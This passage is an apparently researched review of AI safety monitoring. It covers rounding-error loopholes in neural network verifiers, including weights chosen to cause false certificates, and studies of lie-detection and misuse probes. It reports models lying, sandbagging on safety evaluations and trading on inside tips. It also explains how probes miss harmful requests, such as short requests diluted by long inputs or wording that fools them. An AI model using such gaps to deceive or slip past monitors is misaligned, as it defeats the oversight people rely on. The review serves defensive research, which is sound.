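The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from worst-case estimates, not from the stricter test catching false certificates. On average, the allowance E was slightly larger than L · ε on CIFAR-10 but only 8% of L · ε on EMNIST-ByClass, which used the same network design. CIFAR-10 inputs contain more numbers and are larger relative to ε, which raises the estimate.

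ERAN, an older tool, also accounts for rounding. Even after Murray changed it to underestimate rounding error, it kept at most 70% of its certified and correctly classified cases on four image sets, and 99.6% on the fifth, MNIST. Murray's certifier kept at least 98% on four sets and 77% on CIFAR-10. A computer has checked the mathematics behind the certifier, but not the Python program that implements it.

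Neither tool certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. In that format, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹. CIFAR-10 inputs have n = 3,072 numbers, so n · u is 1.5 and the possible rounding error exceeds the total size of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, n · u is about 0.0002.

Complete verifiers would need a different remedy. Many use mixed-integer linear programming, in which a variable that must be 0 or 1 represents whether each unstable ReLU is off or on, and all other constraints are linear. Jia and Rinard considered solving such problems exactly, with fractions instead of rounded numbers. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) has since described the first release of the solver SCIP to give users an exact mode. But according to Jia and Rinard, the verifier must also derive the constraints exactly, and the deployed network must itself compute exactly, which ordinary software does not do. FMIPVerify,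 a 2024 tool, accounts for the network's rounding, but Murray reports that it has been tested only on small networks that take 7 × 7 pixel images.

Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 such programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%.

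### Stating the number type

Verification problems have often left the arithmetic unspecified. VNN-LIB, the language used to write properties for VNN-COMP, had no way to specify it until *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) added number types. A user can now declare, for example, that a network takes 32-bit inputs, and a tool must interpret the problem accordingly. If the user chooses the type "real", the tool may treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and the user accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

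Existing verifiers can thus remain in use without an implied guarantee about rounding. But a declared type does not specify the order of additions. The properties refer to networks stored in the ONNX file format, which still has no formal definition of what a stored network computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format but had announced no release date as of 2026.

### What a checkable proof covers

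Some verifiers now write out a proof with each "verified" answer. A verifier can settle the small network h = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) by splitting it into two cases at x = 0. The proof would list both cases, each with the inequalities that a counterexample would have to satisfy. A checker would then confirm that the cases cover every permitted x and that the inequalities in each case contradict each other.

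Rounding errors can also occur in the proof checker itself. Marabou's built-in proof checker computes with floating-point numbers, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes checking proofs with exact fractions, so that the solver's rounding cannot affect the verdict. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have built the first certified checker for neural network proofs.

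A common proof format also makes it easier to use a checker from another team. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combined Marabou with a SAT solver. The resulting tool produced proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent program could check them. It produced valid proofs in "the vast majority of cases", so some answers lacked one.

Proof size is another obstacle, because a proof may have to record a huge number of splits and bounds. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026), Isac and colleagues removed unnecessary facts that the verifier had derived. This made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but the verifier took 7–20% longer to run.

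A valid proof of this kind shows that the property holds for the constraints given to the checker, usually in exact arithmetic. It doesn't show that the verifier translated the network file into the right constraints. It also doesn't account for the deployed network's rounding, order of additions, software library or processor. DRAT proofs for SAT solvers have no comparable rounding gap, because a formula's variables are only true or false.

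### Ordinary trained networks

For a normally trained network in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is probably a minor risk as long as the correct label scores well above the others. Murray searched three image classifiers for false certificates around every test image that a certifier assuming exact arithmetic had certified at the usual ε of 0.141 to 0.3. The search found none, although it could have missed some. False certificates did occur at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice.

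To produce a false certificate, rounding errors must exceed both the input's spare lead and the slack in the certifier's bounds. Complete verifiers have almost no slack, so only the lead protects them. Rounding has caused trouble in cases such as VNN-COMP's disputed counterexamples and VeriStress-GT networks tested at 99.9% of their exact radius, and most of these cases have a very small lead.

Lower numerical precision reduces the safety margin. When Murray ran the same classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at distances of up to 0.009, about a sixteenth of the smallest usual ε. Many AI chips use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a proof for the 32-bit version of a network is weaker evidence about the version that runs on those chips.

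A network's supplier can also choose weights that enlarge its rounding errors. Murray altered the three classifiers in this way, and each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The certifier that assumed exact arithmetic then issued at least 24 false certificates for ordinary MNIST test images and at least 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 images it certified. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger ε gives no guarantee against this, because the supplier can scale up the errors too. Murray's rounding-aware certifier rejected all of these false certificates, but it also certified nothing else on the altered networks.

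## Lie-detection probes on difficult test sets

People can usually check a neural network verifier's disputed answer by running the network on the input in question. A lie detector's answer is harder to check, because a false statement is a lie only if the model making it believes it is false. A model that says Tripoli is in Egypt may be lying, mistaken or playing a role, and the sentence reads the same in each case. Researchers therefore train probes to detect lies from the model's activations. These probes have scored almost perfectly on some test sets and worse than chance on others.

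### Training a deception probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for much of the later work. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), training starts from plain facts such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The researchers feed each fact to the model twice, as if the model had written it. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other has "deceptive" in place of "honest". They record the activations at one layer for every token of the fact except the last five. The remaining text, "The blue whale is the", could still become a true or false sentence, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction.

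Each recorded token gives a vector x and a label y, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. The probe estimates the probability of deception as

p = σ(w·x + b)

and training looks for the weights w and offset b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is small when p is close to 1 for deceptive tokens and close to 0 for honest ones. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training sentences. To score a new reply, the researchers average w·x + b over its tokens and compare the result with a threshold.

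Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on less artificial cases. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the design as training on instructed deception and testing on spontaneous deception. In one setting, the model acts as a stock-trading agent, trades on an inside tip against company policy, and then has to explain the trade to its boss. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of the test sets, with the language model GPT-4o labelling each reply as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

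The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on the insider trading and underperformance sets. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, its reported recall was at least 96%.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the recall figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of all tokens in the harmless replies scored above it, when the aim was for 1% of the replies to have an average score above it. After they corrected this, recall on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

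An invented example shows how the mistake can set the threshold too low. Suppose 97 of 100 harmless replies have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and the other three have 10 tokens each and average scores of 4, 5 and 6. The short replies supply only 30 of 97,030 tokens, so the token-based threshold stays near 0 and all three raise false alarms. Flagging only 1% of the harmless replies requires a threshold between 5 and 6. That threshold would miss deceptive replies that score 3, which the lower one would catch. The AUROC figures don't depend on a threshold, so this mistake did not affect them.

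### Negations and random words

Earlier probes had also seemed accurate until researchers changed the test. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small networks to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The statements covered topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and each probe was tested on a topic left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the model LLaMA 30B and then inserted negations, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negation reverses a statement's truth, so they could work out the new answers from the old ones. The ranges below cover probes at three layers.

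| Topic | Accuracy on plain statements | Accuracy on negated statements | Accuracy on negated statements after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The extra training data included the tested statements without their negations, along with negated statements on the other topic. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training sentences, such as whether the words belong together. For example, "Earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't".

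Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements can separate truth from negation. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used one direction in the activations for truth and another for whether a statement is negated. Their classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

Another line of research tried to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), published by Burns and colleagues, adds each possible answer to a question and trains a probe whose outputs for the two versions behave like probabilities. For a film review, let p⁺ be the output when the text ends with "positive" and p⁻ the output when it ends with "negative". The method minimises

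[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero if the outputs add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. A probe that correctly identifies which reviews are positive can make both parts zero.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any other yes-or-no feature can also have zero loss. In their experiment, they added "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. A probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for "Banana", and the reverse for "Shed", has zero loss. Many of the trained probes separated the two words perfectly but classified the reviews themselves no better than chance.

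A more realistic distraction also misled the probes. When the prompt contained the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion of the film instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end. A probe trained with labels did well in all these experiments, but labeling data for lie detection requires knowing what the model believes.

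### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench from replies by four open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. The test sets vary the reason for lying and the kind of belief the lie contradicts.

| Test set | Why the model lies | What the lie is about |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed Deception | The prompt tells it to | General facts |
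| Convincing Game | The prompt asks it to convince the user of something | Itself, such as whether it is a human or an AI |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The right answer would help somebody do harm | Biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Admitting knowledge could help somebody do harm | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous |
| Gender Secret | Fine-tuning taught it to keep a secret | The user's gender |
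| Soft Trigger | Fine-tuning taught it to do badly when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | Yes-or-no questions about a text |

The researchers label a reply by comparing it with what the model says elsewhere. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that a reply counts as an instructed lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. In Gender Secret, a denial counts as a lie if the model's other answers show that it has the user's gender in mind.

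The detectors included a language model that judged transcripts and probes that read either the reply or the answer to a follow-up question about it. Cooney and colleagues describe the original probe results as close to chance in many settings. Detectors did especially badly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. For example, a reader can't tell from "I don't know your gender" whether the model is hiding anything. On Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, a probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies.

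*Beyond Liars' Bench* repeated the tests on four of the sets, using activations from Mistral Small. It trained its probes on contrasting examples and on DolusChat, a large collection of truthful and dishonest replies. The table gives AUROC at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Test set | Probe on the reply | Probe on a follow-up question | Follow-up probe trained on the same set |
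|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With the default threshold, the probe on the reply caught 99% of the lies in Convincing Game, 10% in Gender Secret and almost none in Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report. Reversing its verdicts would raise its score on that last set from 0.13 to 0.87 but ruin its results on Convincing Game, so a user would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. More flexible probes brought little improvement, and neither did more varied training data. A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training data for any test set.

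The last column suggests that the activations contain something that separates the lies from the honest replies, and that probes trained elsewhere miss it. This may not be a sign of lying, because a probe trained within a set can use any difference between its two groups, as the "Banana" experiment showed. The lies may also not always have been the tested model's own. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the benchmark has Convincing Game transcripts for Llama and Gemma but not for Mistral, so Mistral's activations in that set presumably came from processing another model's text.

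If lies differ this much, a separate probe for each kind might work better. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with the smaller model Gemma 2 9B on ten test sets from Liars' Bench and other collections. They varied the pair of instructions used in training, and this choice explained about 71% of the variation in the probes' results. The average AUROC was 0.689 with the default instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative, and 0.797 when the best of 23 specialised probes was chosen for each set. On questions from MASK, a collection of prompts that pressure models to lie, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.37 to 0.70.

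The researchers chose these specialised probes after seeing the test results, and the best of 23 will usually look better than average by luck alone. In a separate experiment with synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception beforehand, specialised probes still often beat the default.

### What counts as a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test these detectors. It is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a case as strategic requires evidence about the system's beliefs and goals.

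Some deceptive behaviour involves no such beliefs. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door, then just plays once outside, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doubts it, that suggests habit more than strategy. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply have learned a response to the name. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances, as with the dog, and watching whether the behaviour changes as a strategy would.

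Role-play causes more trouble. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The insider trading test has a similar problem because its prompt also gives the model an elaborate role.

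A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. This difficulty disappeared when the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. After a MASK prompt, the model also nearly always dropped its claim once told that it could stop role-playing. If the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about itself, its later claim to be Qwen was honest. The Convincing Game inspired this experiment, and some of the "lies" in it may be honest in the same sense.

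Another possibility is that some wrong answers to the harm-pressure questions may have been attempts to refuse while still following the format instruction. An early version of the questions told the model that a right answer would help build a bioweapon and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

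Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

- Detect known falsehoods and leave intent aside. This makes examples easier to produce, but the tester still has to establish what the model believes, and fiction remains a doubtful case.
- Take the labels from the model's written reasoning. An explicit plan to deceive is usually clear evidence. But a detector tested only on such cases may fail when the model doesn't write its plan down.
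- Fine-tune a belief into the model. The tester then has to check that the model acquired the belief and didn't just learn to repeat certain sentences.
- Study deception in ordinary use, where actions give more evidence than words do. Such cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all.
- Hope that a detector trained on simple cases also works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody could confirm it without strategic examples.

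### Prompted lies and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, applied several of these ideas in tests of 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For prompted lies, they chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again after one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. Detection generally worked better on the more capable models.

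They also trained 13 models to lie about themselves or the user. To check that false replies were lies, the researchers kept only those whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. One model, for example, denies knowing that the user is a woman. But when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. The researchers tested such models on new tasks where gender mattered. The version based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended belief in 78% of cases, compared with 49% for one of the Gender Secret models in Liars' Bench.

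The next table compares median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies. Random guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues' own method, the "Did you lie?" probe, reads a model's activations at the "yes" or "no" it gives when asked whether it lied in its last message. The training data include both liars that confess and liars that deny lying, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the label.

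A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's score fell partly because its threshold no longer separated lies from honest replies. The probe still ranked many lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75, down from 0.91.

To find out whether fine-tuning or the type of lie caused the failures, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender secret in its prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.50 there too, so it fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

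Other work from 2026 also finds that prompted lies are easier to detect. *Rift* (2026) converts the activations of different models into a common form and reports that a probe trained on Qwen also detects prompted deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and across languages. The honest prompts were shorter than the lying ones, so the researchers padded them to equal length to rule out length as the explanation. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for one Llama model and 0.98 for a larger one on DolusChat. But the test replies include both prompted lies and lies the model told without being instructed to. The detector separated the prompted lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones.

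### Flat-earthers and square brackets

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to find out which features the probes respond to. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models questions with clear answers, once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The first author checked all the retained replies.

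A probe can pass this test by recognising the character's prompt, because every false reply follows one. The researchers therefore also placed both replies after the same character prompt. They then built three sets in which truth runs against another feature:

- Likelihood. Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- Persona belief. The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
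- Compliance. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

These are the AUROC figures for Llama. Here 1 means that the probe always rates the true answer as more truthful.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
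| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play stories (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" answers | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

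Every older probe in the table rated "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)" most of the time. In most of their training data, honesty goes along with doing what is expected, because models learn to be honest by default.

The new probe is trained on the same simple facts as the probe trained on true and false statements, plus chemical symbols. The most important addition is questions whose instructions require the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is "Yes". A probe can't succeed on these by scoring obedient or likely answers highly. Its perfect scores on the last three tests were expected because the researchers designed the training data to separate those features. The result with the same character prompt is better evidence because the training data contained no such characters.

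Other misleading features probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, yet its AUROC with the same character prompt was only 0.17.

### Bad probes, bad labels and different concepts

Wrong labels can make a good probe look mediocre. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the answer key behind Llama's replies in Harm-Pressure Choice. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If a share a of the "lies" are really honest and a share b of the "honest" replies are really lies, and these errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, a probe with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

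0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.13, a perfect probe would appear to score about 0.77. This is a rough estimate, because a wrong answer key doesn't always make the label wrong. A model that makes the same mistake as the answer key and then gives a different answer under pressure may still be lying.

Random errors of this kind pull a score towards 0.5 but not far below it, so the scores of 0.12 and 0.13 on Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report need another explanation. Safety training rewards refusing to share hazardous knowledge, so a probe that has learned to associate honesty with compliance might rate a false denial as honest. This would fit the square-bracket results, though nobody has tested it on the harm-pressure replies.

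The labels in the square-bracket test are arithmetically correct, but the test doesn't quite measure what the Goldowsky-Dill probe was built to detect. The probe was trained to distinguish honest from deceptive intent, using the same sentences under honest and deceptive instructions. In the test, the researchers wrote both answers into the model's reply themselves. A detector of intent might reasonably find no deception in "[11]", but it should not rate "(13)" as more deceptive, so the low score still counts against the probe.

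Whether a probe should flag the flat-earther's statements depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, because a falsehood misleads the user whatever the model's intent. Under a definition based on intent, a model that openly plays a flat-earther on request may not be lying, in which case the probe is right not to flag it. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception.

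Even with a shared definition, testers would face a circular problem that Cooney and colleagues describe. To prove that a reply is a lie, the tester must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every confirmed lie in a test set is therefore one that some method could already expose, at least in another context. Lies that no existing method can expose are left out, so a detector's recall on the set may overstate the share of lies it would catch in use.

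## Misuse probes on long and unfamiliar inputs

A request for help with a crime is easier to label than a lie, because people can judge it without knowing what the model believes. But probes that flag such requests can miss a harmful request in a long input, and they often react to wording instead of harm. Nearly all the traffic they screen is harmless, so even at a low false alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber real cases.

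### Nine test sets for one task

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for cyberattack requests on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on nine sets of prompts. Four sets were harmless:

- short everyday prompts, with training prompts from one Google product and test prompts from another
- short security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked
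- conversations about security that never turn malicious
- coding requests padded with software repositories to more than 900,000 tokens on average

The five harmful sets contained short requests, conversations that gradually turned malicious, long prompts with a request placed before, after or among repositories, and two kinds of disguised request. The training data included short prompts and conversations but no long prompts.

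### How averaging hides a short request

Suppose a probe averages its token scores and raises an alarm above 0. The 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token input, the average is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2, which triggers the alarm. In a 2,000-token input, it is (20 × 5 − 1,980)/2,000 = −0.94, and the probe misses the request. The average drops below 0 once the input exceeds 120 tokens.

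Other ways of combining the scores give different results. The last column shows a harmless input of 2,000 tokens in which one stray token scores 5.

| Method | 100 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Average with weight e^score | 4.94 | 3.82 | −0.95 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest moving average, half the weight on the newest token | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
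| Highest average of ten tokens in a row | 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.4 |

Weighting the high scores more heavily only postpones the problem, and in this example the weighted average turns negative at about 40,000 tokens. Taking the maximum score avoids diluting the request, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, an input of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The ten-token window prevents a single stray token from raising an alarm while still detecting a run of high scores.

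Kramár and colleagues' results largely follow this pattern. Their attention probes learn the weights separately from the scores, and the window probe also uses learned weights within each window.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
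| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.8% | 38.14% |
| Ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. The window probe got most of the benefit when trained on short prompts.

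The overall error depends heavily on the weights. Kramár and colleagues say they weighted false alarms on everyday traffic at 50, misses at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2, but their published totals match a weight of 2 for misses. With a weight of 5, two probes would swap ranks, with the moving average at 8.5% error and the plain average at 12.3%.

The long attacks also suited short windows, because each was a compact request surrounded by unrelated code. Harm that builds up over a long session might not produce ten suspicious tokens in a row. Alfano and colleagues' probe, trained on long agent sessions, instead updates a running summary at every token, so earlier messages can affect later scores. It still became worse at detecting misuse as the preceding text grew, as did the other probes and the language models they tested. Only 29 sessions reached 128,000 preceding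 tokens, and long sessions also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

### High-stakes requests

Averaging can work well when the evidence is spread across the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o for examples directly, it relied too much on certain words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in various tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples whose labels were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

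The six test sets came from other sources and included medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use. The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, although they were trained only on synthetic examples. Plain averaging and two kinds of weighted averaging did best, while the maximum and the rolling window did worse on most sets. This is the opposite of the long-prompt result, probably because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

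The probe would perform worse in use than its AUROC of 0.91 suggests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. The test sets were probably also easier than real traffic, since the researchers discarded cases that GPT-4o labeled ambiguous.

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the training data noticeably improved the probe. Single words caused some errors. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". Dilution also occurred in short texts. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

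### Wording or harm?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes respond to harm at all. They trained probes on the last token's activations in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using harmless prompts from one public collection and harmful prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts.

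Four further tests help to explain the drop:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84–100% on the familiar collections. A probe can therefore pass that test without recognising harm, though this doesn't prove that it does.
- **Harmless twins.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of the results.
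- **Paraphrased twins.** When GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly.
- **Alarming words.** The probes flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

The twins are the most convincing evidence because they keep the form of the harmful prompts but remove the harm. But the results may reflect the training data more than probes in general. If all the harmful training prompts share a style that the harmless ones lack, a classifier can separate the two by style alone. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in their training data, and their window probe flagged only 6.7% of such questions in its test. The two tests used different models and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

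When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each collection, so the information was available to them. Probes may do better if the model has just read such a question. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations improves probes, particularly with little training data or unfamiliar inputs. The model then has to process extra text, which presumably offsets some of the compute saved by using a probe.

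### Ten million requests

Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Requests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009% for half the alarms to be real at the same recall. Showing that a probe achieves this rate would take about 33,000 randomly drawn harmless requests with no false alarms, by the rule of three.

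Blocking every flagged request would therefore mostly hurt innocent users. Companies can use the probe to decide which requests deserve a more resource-intensive check. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes perform as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, add almost no compute, and work well as a first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) likewise reserves compute-intensive classification for flagged content. In OpenAI's system for internal traffic, the probes and a model-based reviewer are followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

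In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe clears requests that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a second, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

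A second stage would probably remove fewer false alarms than Flash's results on short everyday prompts suggest. The probe's false alarms are likely to be unusually suspicious-looking requests, and Flash flagged 14.1% of the harmless security questions, compared with 0.3% of the everyday prompts. Of the 99,990 false alarms in the example, about 14,100 would remain at the higher rate and about 300 at the lower one. The second stage would also wrongly clear some of the 900 harmful requests.

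McKenzie and colleagues' combined system has a different weakness. It sends the requests whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then averages the model's score with the probe's. This suits their test sets because half the requests are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes requests. If only one request in a hundred were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary low-stakes requests, and the language model would mostly review those.

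### Which harmless cases to include

A random sample of everyday traffic is needed to estimate the number of false alarms, but it contains few of the harmless cases that probes find hard. A test set should add at least these:

- **Legitimate work on the same subject.** For cyber misuse, this includes code reviews, accounts of past attacks and exercises from security courses. Experts should label them, because the boundary is often subtle.
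- **Harmless twins of the harmful requests.** Each pair should share its sentence structure and, where possible, its alarming words, so that a probe cannot separate the two by style.
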